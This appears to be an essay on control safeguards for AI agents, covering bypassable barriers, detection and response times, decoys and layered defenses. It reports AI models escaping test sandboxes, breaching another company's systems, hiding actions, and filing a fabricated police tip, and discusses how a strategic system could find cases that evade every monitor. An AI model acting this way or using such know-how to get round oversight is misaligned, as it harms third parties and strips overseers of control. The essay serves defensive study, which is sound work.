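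Povey sorts actions into three groups. Legitimate actions are those the rules already allow, and dangerous actions stay blocked. Questionable actions fall in between. One example is reading a colleague's email, which is usually wrong but occasionally necessary. A user may take a questionable action if the system can establish who did it, keep a record that nobody can rewrite, and restore the data afterward. Povey built a prototype for Unix that logged such actions and could reverse changes to files.

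The scheme assumes that most users are trustworthy and cooperative, and that they rarely need to override anything. According to Zurko, the workshop discussed at length whether the scheme could also apply to hostile automated programs. Povey's partial answer is that an untrusted program could safely be allowed to change files if the system can detect and reverse every change. That would work for an agent tidying folders, since the owner can restore a deleted file without first deciding whether to trust the agent. An agent that sends email is a poor fit, because nobody can reliably take back a message that a customer has read.

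An official override also makes unofficial bypasses more suspicious. Suppose an agent may open a restricted folder if it gives its name and a reason. Few harmless agents that need the folder will then bypass the block, because the official route is easier. People can also check the stated reason. If an agent writes that the finance team approved a deletion, for example, they can ask the finance team.

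Hospitals have used this approach for years and call it "break the glass", after the pane people smash to reach a fire alarm. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* explains that care is often too unpredictable to fit strict rules about who may see which record, so clinicians need a way past those rules in an emergency. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) describes the usual conditions: the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterward. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* warns that the bypass also lets every employee trained for emergencies open confidential records without a medical reason.

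Break-the-glass access meets only part of Povey's standard. The hospital can identify the employee and keep a record, but it can't make the employee forget a diagnosis. Protection therefore depends on the review and on employees expecting a reviewer to notice misuse.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital whose electronic patient records relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used the exceptions so often and so widely that they were no longer exceptional. The logs were huge, and many of the reasons recorded in them were either stock phrases from a menu or too vague to help. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that searching the logs for misuse was not feasible.

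The reason follows from Axelsson's arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five employees a month at each of two hospitals override the block to open a record out of curiosity. At the first hospital, staff otherwise override it only in 20 real emergencies, so one override in five is improper and a reviewer can check all 25 in an afternoon. At the second, staff also override it 5,000 times a month for routine work, so the five improper cases make up 0.1 percent of the log. They are harder to find there because the hospital's rules don't fit the work that honest employees do.

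Where staff had given informative reasons, Røstad and Edsberg could also use the log to start working out what access people regularly needed and how the hospital might grant it without an override. Each routine need covered by the ordinary rules keeps many harmless entries out of the log. Similarly, if an AI agent asks for the same folder every Monday and its owner always agrees, the owner should grant standing access so that unusual requests stand out.

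*Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) proposes varying how strictly a system enforces some rules according to the evidence. It separates core prohibitions, which prevent disaster, from ancillary ones, which make a disaster harder to bring about. The system always enforces the core prohibitions, but enforces the ancillary ones only after a threshold that depends partly on the user's history and on how much the system trusts that user. The owner of an AI agent could therefore overlook one odd request but tighten the limits after several. The owner would use hard barriers to prevent disasters and bypassable safeguards to learn about the agent's intentions, since no owner should learn those by letting the agent cause a disaster.

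### What failed attempts add

Failed attempts can provide much of this evidence without the damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that during training, the model tried to get past limits on its network access in about 0.05 percent of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. A record of only the successes would have left out about four in five of the episodes with an attempt.

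A failed bypass attempt often reveals nearly as much about a system's aims as a successful one, because the system made the same choice in both cases. A successful attempt also shows what the system does next. In every successful case that Anthropic observed, the model used its access only to complete its assigned task. This suggests that the model bypassed the barrier for the sake of the task, and a barrier that stopped every attempt would not have produced this evidence.

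Failed attempts also show an owner where a system has no permitted way to do its task. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions during internal use were most common when the model lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. The company can fix these faults, and the record would then contain fewer innocent bypass attempts, just as a hospital's would with better access rules.

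The bypass attempts that Anthropic's monitoring detected were never subtle and often failed. This is reassuring only about those attempts, since monitoring would be most likely to miss subtle ones. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model tried to hide what they had done, so bypass attempts aren't reliably clumsy.

A system's response to a block can reveal more than its first attempt. The earlier versions made some attempts after explicit warnings not to work around an obstacle. In one case, the model acknowledged that a block was appropriate and then tried to get past it, until a further check stopped it. The first attempt might have been a mistake about the limits, but the model's acknowledgment rules out that explanation for the second. An owner who records only the number of blocked commands would miss this difference, because two confused agents making one attempt each would look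 the same as one agent that tried again after acknowledging the block.

Even so, a system that knowingly crosses a limit doesn't necessarily have a hidden aim. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it often recognized such acts as violations while committing them. But after a substantial investigation, the company was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no unrelated goal. If so, a clear rule does more to rule out ignorance than overeagerness as the reason for a crossing. In the earlier calculation, suppose the clear rule cut crossings by the other systems only to 0.5 percent, because some of them still crossed the limit to finish their tasks. A crossing would then raise the probability of serious misalignment to about 29 percent instead of 67. That is still enough to justify a close look, but the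 owner should expect most such investigations to find an overeager agent.

An attempt by one agent is also evidence about others. Copies of an AI model share the same training, so if one copy tries to get past a rule, the others may well do the same in a similar situation. A company that runs a thousand copies can learn about all of them from one blocked command if someone reviews it, whereas a company that catches one employee stealing learns little about its other employees.

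Failed attempts also give some information about the barrier. If no agent has ever tested a barrier, its perfect record is no evidence that it works. If 500 independent attempts have all failed, the owner can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.6 percent of such attempts would succeed, because at any higher success rate the chance of 500 straight failures would be less than 5 percent. The estimate covers only the kinds of attempts agents have made so far, and a more capable model may try something else.

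## Delay, detection and response

A barrier that an agent will eventually get past can still prevent harm if somebody stops the agent in the meantime. For example, a burglar with the right tools and enough time can open any safe, so the value of a safe is in how long it delays the burglar.

### How long a barrier has to hold

Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) applied this reasoning to computer networks. Winn Schwartau, a security writer, compares three lengths of time. Protection time (P) is how long a barrier holds, detection time (D) is how long the defender takes to notice the attack, and reaction time (R) is how long the defender then takes to stop it. The system is secure if

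**P > D + R**

In another article, Schwartau gives the example of a jewelry store. Robbers with a hammer get through the window at once, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers expect the police in two minutes, so D + R is 121 seconds. Schwartau calls this the exposure time. The owner can't reduce it to zero, but can work out how much jewelry robbers could carry off in two minutes and insure the store accordingly.

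In Schwartau's network example, an excellent detector notices an attack in 10 seconds. Alerting somebody takes 2 minutes, that person needs 5 minutes to get to a computer, and the repair takes another 2, so the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that 5 minutes is optimistic, since people go to lunch, board planes and sleep. The alert alone can take up to 64 hours to reach anyone, about the length of a weekend.

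Schwartau sets P, the time that protection holds, to zero for networks because nobody knows how long a firewall will withstand a new attack. He wrote in Times Higher Education that faster detection and reaction let a defender rely less on protection that can't be measured. The owner of an AI agent can do a little better by timing how long the agent takes to get past a barrier in a test, but the result applies only to that model. OpenAI's earlier models stopped at the edge of their sandbox and a newer one got out in an hour, so zero is a sensible assumption for any untested model.

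People who guard buildings add the condition that delay counts only after detection. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on physical security, adds up the time an intruder needs to break through barriers and move between them, counting only from when a sensor first detects the intrusion. The total should equal the time the guards need to respond. If a fence takes ten minutes to cut and the first sensor is behind it, those ten minutes don't count, because no guards are on the way yet.

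Suppose an agent tries to get into its company's payroll database, which it has no permission to use. (The numbers are invented.) It needs 60 minutes to get around a filter on its commands and then 40 minutes to get past the database's login. The database raises an alarm after ten failed logins, 5 minutes into the agent's attempt on the login. An employee then needs 40 minutes to see the alarm, work out what is happening and shut the agent down.

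When the alarm goes off, the agent needs only 35 more minutes to get into the database, and it will spend 5 minutes inside before the employee stops it. The database looks safe only if the full 100 minutes that the two barriers hold is compared with the 45 minutes that detection at the database and the response take.

The owner could fix this by having software shut the agent down within a minute of the alarm. Another fix is to put an alarm on the filter as well, so that it goes off 5 minutes into the first stage:

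| Where the first alarm is | Who stops the agent | Minutes the agent still needs | Minutes to stop it | Minutes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Employee | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Database | Software | 35 | 1 | 34 |
| Filter | Employee | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| Filter | Software | 95 | 1 | 94 |

With the earlier alarm, the employee arrives in plenty of time, although neither barrier is any stronger than before.

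Now suppose a new model works ten times faster. It gets through both barriers in 10 minutes and sets off the filter's alarm after half a minute. The employee still needs 40 minutes to respond, which is half an hour too late. The software still stops the model with 8.5 minutes to spare. Because employees won't respond any faster, owners of faster agents will have to rely more on automatic stops.

The margin also needs to be wide, because the time a barrier holds varies. If the agent had the same chance of getting past the login in each minute it tried, and needed 40 minutes on average, the employee, who could stop it 45 minutes after it started on the login, would be too late about 68 percent of the time, and the software, which needs 6 minutes, would be too late about 14 percent of the time.

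An automatic stop also interrupts agents that have only mistyped a password, and an owner who keeps having to restart legitimate work may turn the stop off. Pausing an agent with its work intact is less disruptive than ending its task, so an owner can justify it on weaker evidence and let a person decide later whether the agent should continue.

Some bypassable safeguards cause no delay. An agent that ignores a written rule against deleting files can delete them with one command, and logging the command doesn't slow it down. The owner can instead build a delay into the action. A mail server can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file store can keep deleted folders for thirty days, which gives even a slow reviewer time to restore them. An agent that can change these settings might shorten the delay, so the owner should also set an alert for changes to them.

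### Decoys and professional attackers

A decoy is a fake computer, account or file. It can delay an intruder while raising an alarm, and it causes few false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the Tularosa Study, a controlled experiment on decoys. The participants were 139 professionals who test networks by attacking them. Each spent a day working alone on a separate copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real computers. Some copies also had 50 decoys that looked much like real computers in a scan, but every attack on them failed. The researchers told some participants with decoys and some without that there might be deception on the network.

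The analysis covers 123 people in four groups. One of its measures concerns a single well-known attack on Windows computers:

| Group | People | Successful attacks reported (average) | Detected uses of the Windows attack on real computers (average) | Failure messages from the Windows attack (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 1,121 |
| Warning only | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 1,092 |
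| Decoys only | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 3,015 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1,098 |

People who faced decoys reported far fewer successes, and those who were also warned made the least progress. The effect of a warning without decoys is less certain, because the significant difference in reported successes was between people with decoys and people without. The 3,015 failure messages came from people who didn't know about the decoys and kept repeating an attack that could not work. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think these participants blamed themselves or their tools.

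Decoys also drew effort away from the real computers. When decoys were present, 52 percent of the commands that named a specific computer named a decoy. The researchers found evidence that 13 people stole files when there were no decoys and 6 did when there were, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Participants set off the first decoy alarm after an average of 21 minutes without a warning and 12 minutes with one. Many of those warned seem to have gone looking for the trick, although the researchers had expected that a warning might make attackers hesitate. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". Participants took an average of 129 minutes without a warning and 175 with one to aim the most popular attack tool at a real computer, a difference that could be due to chance. A defender would therefore typically have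 had more than an hour and a half between the first alarm and that first attack, though some attackers were faster than these averages suggest.

Nobody was defending the network during the experiment, so the results show how much time a defender would have had, but not whether anyone would have used it. The participants also risked nothing by being caught, so real intruders might be more careful.

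An AI agent would probably lose much less time to decoys than these professionals did, because it can try fifty computers in minutes. Decoys should still alert the owner, because an agent that hits a login error and searches for other credentials may well try a fake password left for it to find. A strategic system that suspects a trap may leave the fake password alone, but it then has to avoid real passwords that look equally convenient. In the Tularosa Study, decoys still worked when attackers were told about possible deception, so an owner may not need to keep the existence of decoys secret.

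### The break-in at Y-12

Early on July 28, 2012, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had long been known as one of the most secure sites in the country.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how the protesters cut through three fences, reached the uranium building and defaced it. The guards knew immediately that alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. One officer inside the building silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Another pointed a movable camera at the area but didn't notice the protesters breaking through, although they were visible in the picture. Guards heard hammering on the wall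 and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without notice.

*Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the government watchdog group POGO, reports that a single guard took 20 minutes to arrive. The guard took a phone call in the patrol car and noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender. The guard then let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor took charge.

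Some of the equipment had failed too. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another broken device would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone if it had been working. The builders had also left out a barrier that other parts of the site had, which the inspector general thought might have delayed or even prevented the intrusion. Still, the guards did not act in time on the alarm, the camera picture or the sound of hammering, so they would have wasted the extra time that another fence provided.

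The inspector general attributed part of the failure to routine. When a device broke, the site sent an officer to check its alarms in person, and this temporary measure sometimes became permanent. A senior official said that this practice and false alarms may have made the guards complacent. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out how the faults together affected security.

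Two months before the break-in, a government assessment had found that Y-12's systems had a high probability of detecting intruders. The inspector general didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the assessment had covered only the alarm system. An owner of AI agents can make the same mistake by testing only how often a monitor flags planted misbehavior. A better drill continues until somebody has shut the agent down, and is sometimes held outside working hours.

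### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's responders investigated their alarms, unlike the guards at Y-12, but they still let the danger continue. The company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during tests of hacking ability, makes it possible to put the warnings next to the decisions. OpenAI gives these dates, all in 2026:

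| Date | Signal or event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and sees forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July 5 incident still don't know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network, and responders trace the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
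| July 5 | After the server fails, responders find that somebody has gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI takes the server offline, revokes the agents' credentials and blocks the known weaknesses |
| July 7 | The fixes are in place | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8–13 | Agents regain internet access and, from July 11, break into Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI doesn't know |
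| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19–20 | A security tool flags unusual account activity, and evidence links it to Hugging Face | OpenAI stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
| July 25 | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* emphasizes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That is a fair criticism of July, when OpenAI's own alarm went off eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began and the agents had already been inside its systems for days. But it doesn't explain what happened in June, when the alarm came the day after the agents took control of the server on June 26, and the break-in was still two weeks away. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning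 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that people at the company had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access a month before that.

The decision of June 27 is easier to understand because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The responders therefore had an innocent explanation ready, as the guards at Y-12 did for the hammering. One alarm rarely proves much about an agent's aims, but the responders didn't need proof to pause a test, since a pause would have done much less harm than a break-in.

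Stopping the test on June 27 might only have delayed the problem. OpenAI interrupted the agents on July 5, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. Within about a day, the agents were back on the internet by a different route. OpenAI says it had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. A useful response therefore had to include finding out what the agents were doing before restarting them. The team that had watched the message board in May could have helped.

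OpenAI has since changed both its monitoring and its rules for responding. Automated monitors now read models' written reasoning and actions in more of its training and tests, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers, tools to halt a whole class of tests at once, and clearer rules about who may order a pause.

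The pause rule is probably the most important of these changes. Responders now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the same facts could have led them to the opposite decision.

OpenAI also says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff met both 30-minute targets, they would have had plenty of time to respond. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how quickly the monitor would detect something unfamiliar. The times in the new rules are also targets rather than measurements.

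By contrast, Anthropic was slow to detect but quick to respond to the incidents it disclosed that July, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The earliest incidents dated from April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on July 23, found that models might have reached the internet, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic explains that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

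Anthropic has since built a filter that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This response is almost immediate and doesn't depend on anyone being available, but if the filter misses an attempt, the agent can continue until somebody reads the transcript.

### The false police tip

Some harmful acts take only a second, so no one could respond in time to stop them. For example, at about 11:30 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page was on a police site with a form for witnesses.

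Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the account that Anthropic published on October 9. In a false murder tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A person would probably consider a false murder tip destructive, but the model may not have. A plain ban on submitting forms would have made this mistake less likely.

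Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay unacceptable, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes it as a two-month delay in reporting. Most of the 81-day delay was in noticing the tip, and Anthropic told the police nine days after finding it.

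Without the log, Anthropic might never have found the tip. But a log only limits harm once somebody reads it. In this case, no detective saw the message because the police site's spam filter happened to catch it. If the tip had gone through, investigators might have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist, and Anthropic could have spared them most of that work by reading the log the next morning. Fast detection is therefore useful even when it comes too late to stop the act, as long as the damage grows over time. It would help much less with a leaked password that a thief uses within the hour.

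*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, and that the White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents. A disclosure rule could shorten the nine days between discovery and notification, but it would not have shortened the 72 days before discovery. While its detection is too slow to support a weaker barrier, Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behavior.

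### Alarm and approval fatigue

People who hear many false alarms begin to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue. Approval fatigue is the same problem with confirmation prompts. People stop reading the prompts after they have approved hundreds of harmless requests.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users developed approval fatigue within weeks and approve nearly all of its requests. The company concedes that a feature meant to provide oversight could arguably reduce it. Its first remedy was a sandbox in which the agent can edit files in its workspace without approval but can't reach the network by default, which cut the number of approval prompts by 84 percent.

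A user who spends ten minutes a day on 100 prompts has six seconds for each. With 84 percent fewer prompts, the same ten minutes allow more than 37 seconds for each. The remaining prompts should also matter more, because they mostly concern actions outside the sandbox. But Anthropic's figures don't show whether users read them more carefully, and some may just spend less time on prompts.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the work is going wrong, which can be a reasonable use of limited attention. A user who is watching can interrupt an agent that is gradually rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a deletion that takes a second is finished before they can react. An approval prompt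 makes the agent wait until the user decides. Anthropic also warns that watching takes technical skill and attention, and is less likely to work when a user runs many agents at once.

People whose job is to review alarms make similar mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practice. Such flaws can teach a model to cheat. Human reviewers then decide whether each flag is valid, but Anthropic found that they had in some cases dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

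These reviewers had a lot to review, though Anthropic doesn't say they were tired. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and during a freeze of about a month it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. It needs to do both, because reviewers will fall further behind if dismissing a flag takes more work and most flags are still false.

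The effect of fatigue also depends on what happens when nobody responds. An agent waits if a user ignores its confirmation prompt, whereas an intruder carries on if a guard ignores an alarm. OpenAI's plan to end a test when nobody answers a page would make its alarms work more like confirmation prompts. A smaller company could pause an agent after every serious alarm until somebody writes down why it should continue. Tired reviewers may write poor reasons, as the hospital staff did when they overrode limits on patient records, but the agent would at least stay paused if everyone slept through the alarm.

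An owner can also measure fatigue directly by occasionally inserting a fake request that any attentive reader would refuse and that does nothing if approved. If a reviewer refuses nine in ten of these in the first week and five in ten by the eighth, the share of bad requests that get through has risen from 10 to 50 percent, even though the software hasn't changed.

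## Combining several weak layers

A weak safeguard can still be useful behind another one. Suppose a filter stops 90 percent of bad requests, and a reviewer working alone would catch only half of all bad requests. Using both cuts the share that gets through from 10 percent to 5 percent, but only if the requests that get past the filter are no harder for the reviewer to spot than other bad requests.

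Defense in depth means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail.

### From trenches to reactors

The idea comes from the First World War, when French and German armies dug connected lines of trenches behind the front, so that an enemy who broke through one line would run into the next. *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes its use at Hanford, the site in Washington State that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Engineers there gave the reactors several "lines of defense", including sealed fuel rods, trained operators, and a last-resort device that would destroy the reactor to save the operators. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission claimed that even the destruction of a reactor's core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached" (NRC, 2016).

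*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of protection. Careful design and construction prevent most faults, and control systems catch those that still occur. Safety systems handle the accidents the designers foresaw, and emergency measures at the plant limit worse ones. If radioactive material escapes, the authorities protect people nearby. The owner of an AI agent could build a similar sequence from clear instructions, a filter on commands, an automatic stop, backups and a plan for warning anyone affected.

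The advisory group adds that having several levels doesn't justify running a plant without one of them, and that plans for managing a severe accident don't excuse poor design. It calls the independence of the levels a key element.

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known illustration of this idea. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

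### The arithmetic of independent layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, the calculation is simple. Suppose that each layer misses one bad action in ten. Of 1,000 bad actions, 100 get past one layer, 10 get past two and 1 gets past three. In general, if each of n layers fails with probability p,

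**P(all n layers fail) = pⁿ**

If the layers have different failure rates, the owner multiplies those rates together instead.

Several weak layers can be far safer than one strong layer if they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that chance is one in ten, and the single technique is safer.

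### Common causes

Real protections fall between these extremes. A fire at a nuclear plant can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to control it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards. Similarly, an AI agent that obtains an administrator's password might be able to switch off a filter and edit a log.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include such causes. It splits each layer's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that defeat every layer together, and the rest comes from causes that affect only that layer. Harm gets through if a common cause occurs, which has probability βp, or if every layer fails for its own reasons:

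**P(all n layers fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ**

The formula is approximate because both events can happen at once. With p = 0.1, β = 0.1 and three layers, it gives a probability of 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011, that all the layers fail. That is about eleven times the 0.001 probability for fully independent layers, even though 90% of each layer's failures are independent of the other layers.

| Layers | Independent | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
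|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

The failure rate can't fall below βp, however many layers the owner adds. With β = 0.1, a fourth layer reduces it only from 1.07 to 1.01 percent, while halving β with three layers reduces it to 0.59 percent. The owner may therefore do better to look for weaknesses the three layers share than to add a fourth.

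The model leaves out causes that defeat two layers but not the third. The NRC's handbook on risk assessment therefore generally recommends more detailed models, and this one mainly when data are scarce, as they are for AI safeguards. The handbook also shows how easily designers can overlook a shared part. In 1998, the packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. Driving the pumps in two different ways did not protect against a fault in a part that both kinds used.

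### When the same cases are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some bad actions are hard for anything to recognize. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from research on software reliability to describe this. Ghanem applies it to an AI system that writes code and another that checks it, but it works equally well for two safeguards:

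**P(both miss) = average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance**

The covariance measures how much the cases that are hard for one safeguard also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of bad actions are easy to recognize and each safeguard misses 2 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, and each safeguard misses 82 percent of those. Each safeguard then misses 10 percent of bad actions overall. If their misses were independent, 1 percent of bad actions would get past both safeguards. Instead, 6.8 percent do, and nearly all of these are hard cases.

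A 1986 experiment found this effect in people. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defense program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. But redundancy still helped, and taking a majority vote among groups of three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131.

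*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the same thing in safeguards for AI agents, using 560 proposed actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a list of 174 text patterns, such as ones that match dangerous commands. The others were AI models that judged each action.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
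| Pattern list and AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The two judges' result corresponds to a β of about 0.46 in the beta-factor model. Adding a third judge from the same company reduced their joint misses only from 29 to 26, while the pattern list and a single judge together missed 7. Adding a fourth judge, from OpenAI, reduced the 26 misses to 5, but it sent 8 of the 21 additional actions it caught to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. In a separate comparison, the misses of a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as misses overlapped between judges from the same company. Using judges from different companies therefore seems to help less than adding a different kind of check.

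A safeguard's performance on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the others. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the number of bad actions the list missed by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of bad actions on its own, yet caught two or three that got past each group of three judges, if passing an action to a human counts as a miss. An owner who tests each safeguard separately could easily keep the wrong ones.

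The judge that often passed actions to a human had a miss rate of 1.4 percent if every such action counts as caught, but 9.8 percent if none does. If the human reviewer is overloaded, the real miss rate will be closer to 9.8 percent.

Yang's tests detected no link between the pattern list's failures and the judges' failures, but this does not establish that they fail independently. The list missed 53 percent of actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which it was not written to cover. When the list was paired with a judge on another research team's set of risky commands, their failures were about halfway between independent and fully overlapping. None of these tests involved someone choosing actions to get past both layers.

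### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

The agent's training may not make up for weaknesses that safeguards share, because developers combine several training techniques, and these may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system, or from a supervisor less capable than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among weaker systems, then trains a stronger system on the result. Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

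Most of the failure conditions are self-explanatory. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Dangerous generalization means that a model behaves well in training but differently in new situations. In the table, "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail:

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking work no easier than doing it | Dangerous generalization |
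|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

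The three feedback techniques share five of the seven failure conditions, so they add the least to one another. Developers are still most likely to combine these three, because they are cheap and fit easily into current training. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both. That condition threatens six of the seven techniques, and Dung and Mai consider it one of the most pressing research problems.

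The table's entries are judgments rather than measurements. A "yes" means only that failure has a non-negligible chance, so two techniques with identical rows might still fail on different occasions, and nobody could calculate β from the table. Some of the judgments are also unsettled. For example, the table does not list deception or collusion as problems for iterated amplification, but the paper's text warns that the technique's systems may be prone to both.

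Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and other controls on a system that may already be misaligned. They consider those controls promising additional layers because they work so differently from training. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) similarly warns practitioners not to mistake a better-trained model for defense in depth, since the model remains a single layer however much training improves it.

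### An opponent that chooses its route

The formulas treat bad actions as random draws. This is reasonable for careless crossings, but a strategic system can look for actions that every layer handles badly. In the example with easy and hard cases, a random bad action gets past both safeguards 6.8 percent of the time. A system that always picks a hard case gets past both 67 percent of the time, and would get past five such safeguards 37 percent of the time. If it can beat every safeguard every time, p is 1 and pⁿ stays at 1 however many layers are added.

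In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that in AI safety, an intelligent opponent can probe each layer for its weakest point, and a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no quantity of consumer antivirus software and firewalls would stop a government's hackers. One highly secure layer would be better. Extra layers also make a system harder to analyze, and their interactions can create new weaknesses. OscarD acknowledges that layers have advantages too. The first improvements to a new layer often take little effort, different threats may need different protections, and even a layer that fails can slow an attacker down.

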